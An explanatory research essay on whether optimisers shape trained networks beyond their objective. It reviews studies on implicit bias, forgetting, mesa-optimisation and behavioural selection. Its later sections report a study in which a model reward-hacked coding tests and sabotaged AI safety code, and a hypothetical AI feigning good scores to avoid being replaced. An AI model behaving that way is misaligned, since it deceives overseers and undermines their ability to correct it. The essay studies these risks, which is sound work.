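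This does not contradict the original theorem, which limits the length of the goals, but it does raise the question of which parts of the environment an agent knows. Lu and colleagues give the agent a series of bets on a single transition and certify that transition only if the agent's answers fit the true probability. The maximum error they prove for a certified transition is smaller than the original theorem's, at roughly 0.7 instead of 5.3 percentage points in one example with goals of depth 100.

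In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. When the researchers placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it often got stuck in loops. The method identified where this agent could be trusted. But it needs a good estimate of the true probabilities beforehand, and it keeps only the transitions where the agent's answers agree with them, which partly explains the low errors among certified transitions. The agents also planned with explicit models that the researchers had built from random exploration, so this experiment has the same limitation as the one by Richens and colleagues.

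Language models offer a more interesting test, because nobody designs them around a table of transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains that the same network can learn to predict both actions and their results, depending on what text it receives and in what order. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained on the dynamics of text-based environments can track a hidden state over many steps, and that agents make safer decisions with their help. The benefits depend on how much of the possible behaviour the training covers and how complex the environment is. These models learned to predict the next state directly, so their success shows that language models can learn a world model but leaves open whether they must learn one to act well.

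Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, come closer to applying the theorem to language models. They prove a version for agents that are competent only at certain actions and may occasionally fail badly. In this version, one can infer the approximate effects of only those actions from the agent's choices. An agent that can stack blocks must have information about the effects of stacking, but it may have none about pouring water.

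In their experiment, they asked a language model to predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm moved blocks on a table, and a search program used the predictions to choose actions. In one condition, the program considered all actions. In the other, it considered only those the language model had first listed as possible. With three blocks, the restricted search found a rewarding state after an average of 2.75 attempts, while the full search never found one in the four attempts it was allowed. The restricted search also earned more reward with five and seven blocks, although each comparison used only four runs. This shows that a limited model can be more useful than an attempt at a complete one. The experiment does not recover a model from an agent's choices, because the researchers asked for the predictions directly.

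Nayebi suggests that his lottery procedure could work for frontier agents in open-ended settings. A much smaller first experiment could let a language-model agent explore an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, without telling it the transition probabilities. Researchers could then offer the agent bets on how often each transition would occur in 100 attempts. If each bet halved the range of possible counts, they would need about seven bets per transition, or about 14,000 for all 2,000 transitions.

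The theorem guarantees that the recovered probabilities are accurate if the agent bets well, so researchers would learn nothing new from their accuracy alone. They would learn more by testing whether the agent acts on the same probabilities elsewhere. Suppose its bets imply that a stiff door opens on 40% of pushes. Getting through would then take 2.5 pushes on average, so an agent in a hurry should prefer a detour that takes as long as two pushes. If it goes to the door anyway, and keeps doing so when the researchers vary the length of the detour, its bets and its choice of route probably depend on different information.

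## Whether the choice of optimiser changes the result

The five networks that learned the walker's moves differed in architecture, but DragonGod claims that we can treat two optimisers as identical if they have the same objective, set of possible designs and optimisation power. Researchers can test this claim by training networks with different optimisers until they reach the same score, then looking for differences that the score does not measure.

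### Networks found by guessing

A large neural network can fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and some do very badly on new data. Gradient descent usually finds good ones even when nothing in the objective favours them. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), many researchers believe this happens because gradient-based methods have an *implicit bias*, a built-in tendency to reach solutions that generalise well.

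Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, challenged this explanation with a method called "guess and check". It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network classifies all the training images correctly, and starts again if it does not. They tested it on LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights, using two classes of handwritten digits or photographs. The training sets contained only 2 to 32 images, because guessing quickly becomes impractical as images are added. Labelling 16 images correctly by tossing a coin would take 65,536 attempts on average, and labelling 32 would take over four billion.

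Chiang and colleagues showed that this network can classify every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong. Guess and check isn't biased towards good solutions, yet its networks did about as well on the test images as networks with a similar loss trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, which bases each step on a few examples. They explain this with the *volume hypothesis*, which says that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't.

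This could happen with a robot whose controller has ten switches. If the first switch is off, the robot follows the sign at the entrance, and the other nine switches do nothing. If the first switch is on, the other nine select one of 512 fixed lists of turns. Suppose the robot passes its trials if it follows the sign or uses any of 20 of these lists. Then 532 of the 1,024 settings pass, and 512 of those follow the sign. Someone who sets the switches at random until a robot passes has a 96% chance of getting one that follows the sign.

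For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free methods, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping any improvement. Test accuracy was again similar, but they acknowledge that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

### Gradient descent as a random sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already compared optimisers in more detail in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starting weights, stopping each run as soon as the network classified all the training data correctly. They then recorded the labels each trained network gave to a set of test examples and counted how often each complete list of labels occurred.

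They compared these frequencies with a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a network with random weights would produce the same list, given that it fits the training data. Guessing weights at random would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as they get wider.

The posterior probabilities of different lists varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few most probable lists, which tended to be simple and accurate. The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several types of network and data, including images and film reviews, and for four variants of SGD. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported similar agreement for networks that learned Boolean functions, along with some possible signs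 of divergence.

Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards good solutions. They also found smaller differences between optimisers, and changing the number of examples per step had an effect that changing the learning rate could offset. They counted two networks as the same if both gave the test examples the same labels. Their results are therefore evidence that the choice of optimiser makes little difference to predictions on familiar kinds of data, but they can't show whether the networks work the same way inside.

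### What later work has limited

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the guessing experiment and found that the starting weights used in that experiment had made SGD perform worse. With weights between −1 and 1, a network gives very confident answers. Once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is so low that the gradients almost vanish and learning practically stops. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change which class the network chooses.

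Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all of which classified the same 16 training images of zeros and sevens perfectly. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did not improve.

The networks had been matched only on training accuracy, and SGD had also reached a lower loss, which could have explained its higher test accuracy. Peleg and Hein therefore stopped SGD after one pass through the data, when its losses were comparable to those of the guessed networks, and its test accuracy was still higher. They also took guessed networks that already fitted the training data and trained them further with SGD, which improved nearly all of them. These results are strong evidence that gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own, at least with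 very few training examples.

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guessing works better with wider networks, which have more units in each layer. But Peleg and Hein found that adjusting the loss differently to compare networks of different widths reverses this trend. In plain test accuracy, extra width helped SGD but made little difference to guessing.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simpler problem where they could prove results. The learner has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In one experiment, the table had five rows and five columns, and the learner received 15 sums. That is too few to determine 25 unrelated numbers, but every row of the hidden table was a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers were enough to specify it.

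The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices, which act like the layers of a network. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for certain types of layer, guessing gets worse as the layers widen, until it is no better than a single guess that ignores the data. In a very wide random network, the entries of the product are almost independent, so the learner can infer nothing about the other sums from those it has seen. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent solves a two-layer version of this problem when it starts from small weights, so in that case the choice of optimiser determines whether the learner succeeds or does no better than chance.

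Depth has the opposite effect. When many random matrices are multiplied, the rows of the product become nearly multiples of one another, which is the pattern in the hidden table. Alexander and colleagues prove that guessing then almost always succeeds. Peleg and Hein had found that extra layers made guessing worse on images, so the benefit of depth may depend on whether the problem has the kind of structure that deep random networks tend to produce.

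*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) provides the most recent support for the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang consider a network of width *W* and depth *D* whose weights are drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit *n* training examples. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain the data, there are many ways to build its behaviour into the larger one, much as many switch settings made the robot follow the sign. They prove that the chance of an error on a new example is then at most *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring constants and logarithms.

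For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 20 has about 19 million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 can fit the data, the product *wdWD* is only 600,000, so the guarantee requires far fewer examples than the number of weights would suggest. But the guarantee weakens as the network gets wider, and a small share of wrong training labels can make it uninformative. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound for very deep networks is about *W* times that share, so with a width of 1,000 it is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem shows only that random solutions generalise with enough data, so gradient descent could still do better.

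Random guessing has also become practical for adjusting trained language models. A method called RandOpt adds random noise to a model's weights many times, keeps the copies that do best on a task and combines their answers by vote. *Iterative RandOpt*, a post by its developers, describes a version that trains a single model on the result and repeats the process. This version reached 92.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, beating two standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of computation. Because gradient descent had already done the original training, the result suggests only that good solutions are common near a well-trained model, not among all possible weights.

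### Three perfect scores and three predictions

A tiny example shows that DragonGod's claim can't be true in general. Suppose a model predicts the number *ax* + *by* from two inputs *x* and *y*. Its only training example has *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and the answer 5, so any weights with *a* + 2*b* = 5 fit perfectly. Three optimisers start with both weights at zero:

| Optimiser | Final *a* | Final *b* | Prediction for *x* = 3, *y* = 1 |
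|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Adam | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| One weight at a time, starting with *b* | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Gradient descent changes *b* twice as fast as *a*, because the input that *b* multiplies is twice as large. This takes it to the solution closest to its starting point. Adam, a popular variant, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so both weights change by the same amount. The third method adjusts *b* until the error is zero and leaves *a* unchanged.

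All three have the same objective and possible designs, and the same optimisation power if we measure it by the share of designs that score at least as well as the result. More training would not bring them closer together, because none of them has any error left to remove. So the differences can persist even in the limit of optimisation, where DragonGod hoped to ignore optimisation power as well.

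Pascanu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that in large networks too, the optimiser affects what kind of solution the network reaches, although researchers usually judge optimisers by how quickly they reduce the loss. In one case, they link methods that take account of how weights interact, instead of rescaling each weight separately, to more compact internal representations and less forgetting when a network learns a series of tasks. The paper is mainly a call for research, and its case studies show that such differences exist but not how large they usually are.

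### Forgetting at equal performance

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adapting a trained model to a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Among models with the same accuracy on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier ability.

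They attribute this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the original model. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 40% of the time, a rarer correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. In an idealised case, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of the correct ones, so the model gives the common answer 80% of the time and the rarer one 20%. If the supervised data contain only the rarer answer, supervised training raises it to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the relative entropy between the new answers and the original ones is 1 bit after reinforcement learning and 3.3 bits after supervised training.

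In the experiments, the size of this shift on the new task predicted forgetting well, whichever method caused it. In a simple test case, Shenfeld and colleagues built a supervised data set that kept the shift as small as possible, and a model trained on it forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The difference in forgetting therefore comes largely from which correct answers each method trains on. If we keep or discard models only by their accuracy, as in a selection theorem, the two methods have the same objective and their results still differ. This answers a possible defence of DragonGod's claim, that the methods have different objectives.

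*Evolution strategies* can optimise exactly the same reward as reinforcement learning. They make many copies of a model with slightly different random changes to the weights, score each copy, and move the model towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) compared the two methods in language models. In one test that rewarded short answers, evolution strategies kept the model's answers closer to the original ones at similar levels of reward. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes exploited the reward by producing very short nonsense, unless the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the original model.

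A later comparison suggests otherwise. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi and colleagues (2026) found that evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning tasks with a similar amount of computation, but made the model lose much more of its earlier ability. Evolution strategies also changed the model's weights far more.

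The small model above suggests a reason if we add a third weight whose input is zero in the training example. Gradient descent never moves this weight, because it has no effect on the error. Evolution strategies move it a little at every step, because some of the random changes that score well happen to include it. The training score stays perfect, but predictions get worse when the third input is not zero. This could also explain how a model's other abilities can deteriorate while its answers on the trained task stay close to the original ones. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it is too early to say whether one method generally preserves more than the other. In both, though, the reward alone did not determine how much was preserved.

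### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, which is a stricter match than an equal score. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site produced variations of them. The researchers trained the other with SGD to reproduce the finished picture.

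Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and other weights also controlled recognisable features. In the network trained with SGD, changing a weight tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. The researchers call the SGD network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and suspect that this kind of organisation could make large networks worse at generalising and at learning new things.

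This clearly shows that networks with identical outputs can be organised differently inside. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the optimiser. Visitors to Picbreeder had no fixed target, and the skull developed through a long series of other pictures, whereas SGD was given the final skull as its target from the start. To separate these explanations, one could train a network with SGD on the same series of pictures, or use an evolutionary method with only the final picture as its target. The study covers only a few tiny networks, so it doesn't show that large models have the same problem.

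### One score and many goals

The optimiser can also affect what a system aims for. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider trained systems that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective. They call such a system a *mesa-optimiser*, its objective the *mesa-objective*, and the measure used in training the *base objective*.

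In one example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same score until they encounter a door that isn't red or a red thing that isn't a door. The same is true in CoinRun of agents that seek the coin and agents that seek the end of the level, until the coin is placed elsewhere.

More varied training could distinguish these two agents, but even a perfect record of training can't always distinguish agents with different goals. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that nothing else does. The reward comes when the lamp lights up, so the timing shows that the reward is for the lamp and not the button. Yet an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as possible. Training adjusts an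 agent according to its behaviour, so it can't directly favour the agent that wants the lamp on.

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks at random among the goals that fit. Hubinger and colleagues instead describe several biases that would make some goals more likely:

- Because gradient descent improves a network in small steps, a goal that requires fewer working parts may develop first.
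- A preference for short descriptions favours goals that are easy to specify in terms of what the agent observes. For an animal, "avoid pain" is easier to encode than "spread your genes".
- A limit on computing time favours stand-ins that save the agent from working out what leads to the base objective.

A stand-in objective can stop serving the base objective when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well in training, but later learns that it can collect more by vacuuming the soil out of a plant pot.

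Hubinger and colleagues also give a rough model of when an optimiser will produce a system that searches. The optimiser divides a fixed amount of effort between tuning the system's fixed responses and giving it the ability to search. Tuning has to be spread over *N* kinds of environment, while search helps in whichever one the system is in. Suppose the optimiser has 1,000 units of effort, and each unit of search ability takes 50. With ten kinds of environment, tuning provides 100 units of improvement in each, compared with 20 from search. With 100 kinds, tuning provides only ten, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but it gives a reason to think that varied environments favour planning, as the agent structure conjecture predicts. It also suggests that the result depends on how hard it is for the optimiser to find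 a planner.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) criticises the common assumption in such arguments that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In the usual methods, reward changes the agent's weights to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and these need not include any thought about reward. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts litter in a bin, training may strengthen a tendency to approach litter and pick it up. The robot could get more reward by pressing the button its trainer uses to give reward, but if it never pressed that button during training, nothing has strengthened a tendency to press it.

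Turner shows that training an agent with reward need not make it want reward. Some agents could still come to want it, especially if they understand how their training works. Whether an agent does depends on what it explored and on what its existing computations made easy to learn, neither of which is part of the objective.

### Changing how a task is described

Experiments in 2025 used *inoculation prompting* to change what models learned without changing the behaviour that training rewarded. In this technique, developers openly request the unwanted behaviour in the instructions during training and remove the request afterwards.

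*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) fine-tuned a language model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. If the training instructions stated that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered ordinary questions in capitals but in English. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already made Spanish the expected response, so training did little to change which language the model uses without it. The instructions didn't mention capitals, so the model learned to use them in general.

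Anthropic's experiments concerned *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about such tricks and then trained it on programming tasks where the tricks worked. After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

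They then repeated the training with instructions that in effect permitted cheating. The model still cheated on over 99% of the tasks, but measures of its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. It seems that a model that cheats against its instructions learns something about how to treat instructions and the people who give them, while a model with permission learns mainly how to exploit the tests.

The optimiser and the reward were the same in both conditions, so these experiments do not test DragonGod's claim directly. They are evidence against a broader assumption behind it, that we can predict what a system is like from the objective alone. The two models had nearly identical scores and cheated about equally often in training, but a sentence that did not affect the scores changed what the cheating meant in context.

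### What no optimiser can change

A universal theorem covers every policy above its threshold, however the policy was produced, so none of these findings refutes one. The optimiser can affect only what the theorem does not determine, such as where a robot stores the colour of the sign it has to remember.

This reply is correct, and it makes the comparisons more useful. If two networks meet the same performance condition but only one has property *P*, no universal theorem can derive *P* from that condition. The pairs of networks in Kumar and colleagues' study show that a network's output alone can't prove that its internal organisation is tidy.

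We can sometimes make a difference between optimisers show up as a difference in performance by adding tests to the metric, but only if we know which tests to add. If the score in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments had included the earlier tasks, the models that forgot more would have scored lower, and a theorem about high scorers could have excluded them. Likewise, adding mazes with blue doors would exclude agents that seek red things.

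A universal theorem could guarantee that two agents both understand the maze, even if one seeks doors and the other seeks red things. It would leave open what each agent seeks, which may be what people most want to know. Answering that question requires a tendency result, which requires some account of the optimiser.

### Combining selection with a starting point

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) divides an AI system into *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the system that influence its actions. A pattern gains or loses influence depending on whether the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen or weaken it. To predict a system's motivations, we therefore ask which patterns would cause the behaviour that gets selected, and how likely each pattern was to arise.

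Several different motivations can do equally well by this standard. One system might want a high score for its own sake. Another might want power in the long run and aim for a high score because developers will otherwise modify or replace it. A third might have several narrower drives that happen to produce the right behaviour together in training. Selection alone can't distinguish between these systems if they act the same way. The prediction then depends on a *prior*, which reflects things like the original training data, the architecture and the optimiser's bias towards simple solutions.

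A numerical version of the maze example shows how the two parts combine. Suppose that, before selection, 10% of candidate agents seek doors, 30% seek red things, 1% seek reward itself, and the rest wander and never succeed. If all the doors in training are red, the first three types always succeed. Selection removes the wanderers but keeps the others in the ratio 10 to 30 to 1. About 73% of the surviving agents seek red things, 24% seek doors and 2% seek reward.

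Now suppose that 5% of the doors are blue and that agents which seek red things fail in mazes with blue doors. If the number of agents of each type grows in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of red-seekers to door-seekers falls by a factor of 0.95 per round. After 100 rounds it is less than a hundredth of what it was. About 89% of the agents now seek doors, 9% seek reward and under 2% seek red things, even though the prior favoured red-seekers over door-seekers by three to one. But there are still ten door-seekers for every reward-seeker, because the two types have succeeded equally in every maze, and further rounds of the same training will not change that.

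The model can also explain why inoculation prompting works. When a language model cheats without permission during training, training strengthens the patterns that led it to cheat, including a general willingness to subvert its instructions. If the prompt permits cheating, ordinary obedience produces the same behaviour. Obedience is already strong in a language model that has learned to follow instructions, so training does little to strengthen the more troubling patterns.

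This framework gives a more defensible version of DragonGod's claim, which is that two optimisers will favour the same systems if they select for the same behaviour, start from the same prior, and have no trouble reaching the best designs. But nobody can yet measure the prior over a large model's possible motivations. Gradient descent also gradually changes a single network in which many patterns interact, whereas the maze calculation assumes a choice among complete agents. The order of training can matter too, since a pattern that becomes strong early may produce the behaviour that training rewards later and leave nothing for a rival pattern to improve. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the model as a way to organise predictions, not as a theorem. Researchers could test it by estimating how often each motivation appears early in training, predicting the final proportions from the rewards, and comparing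 the predictions across several optimisers.
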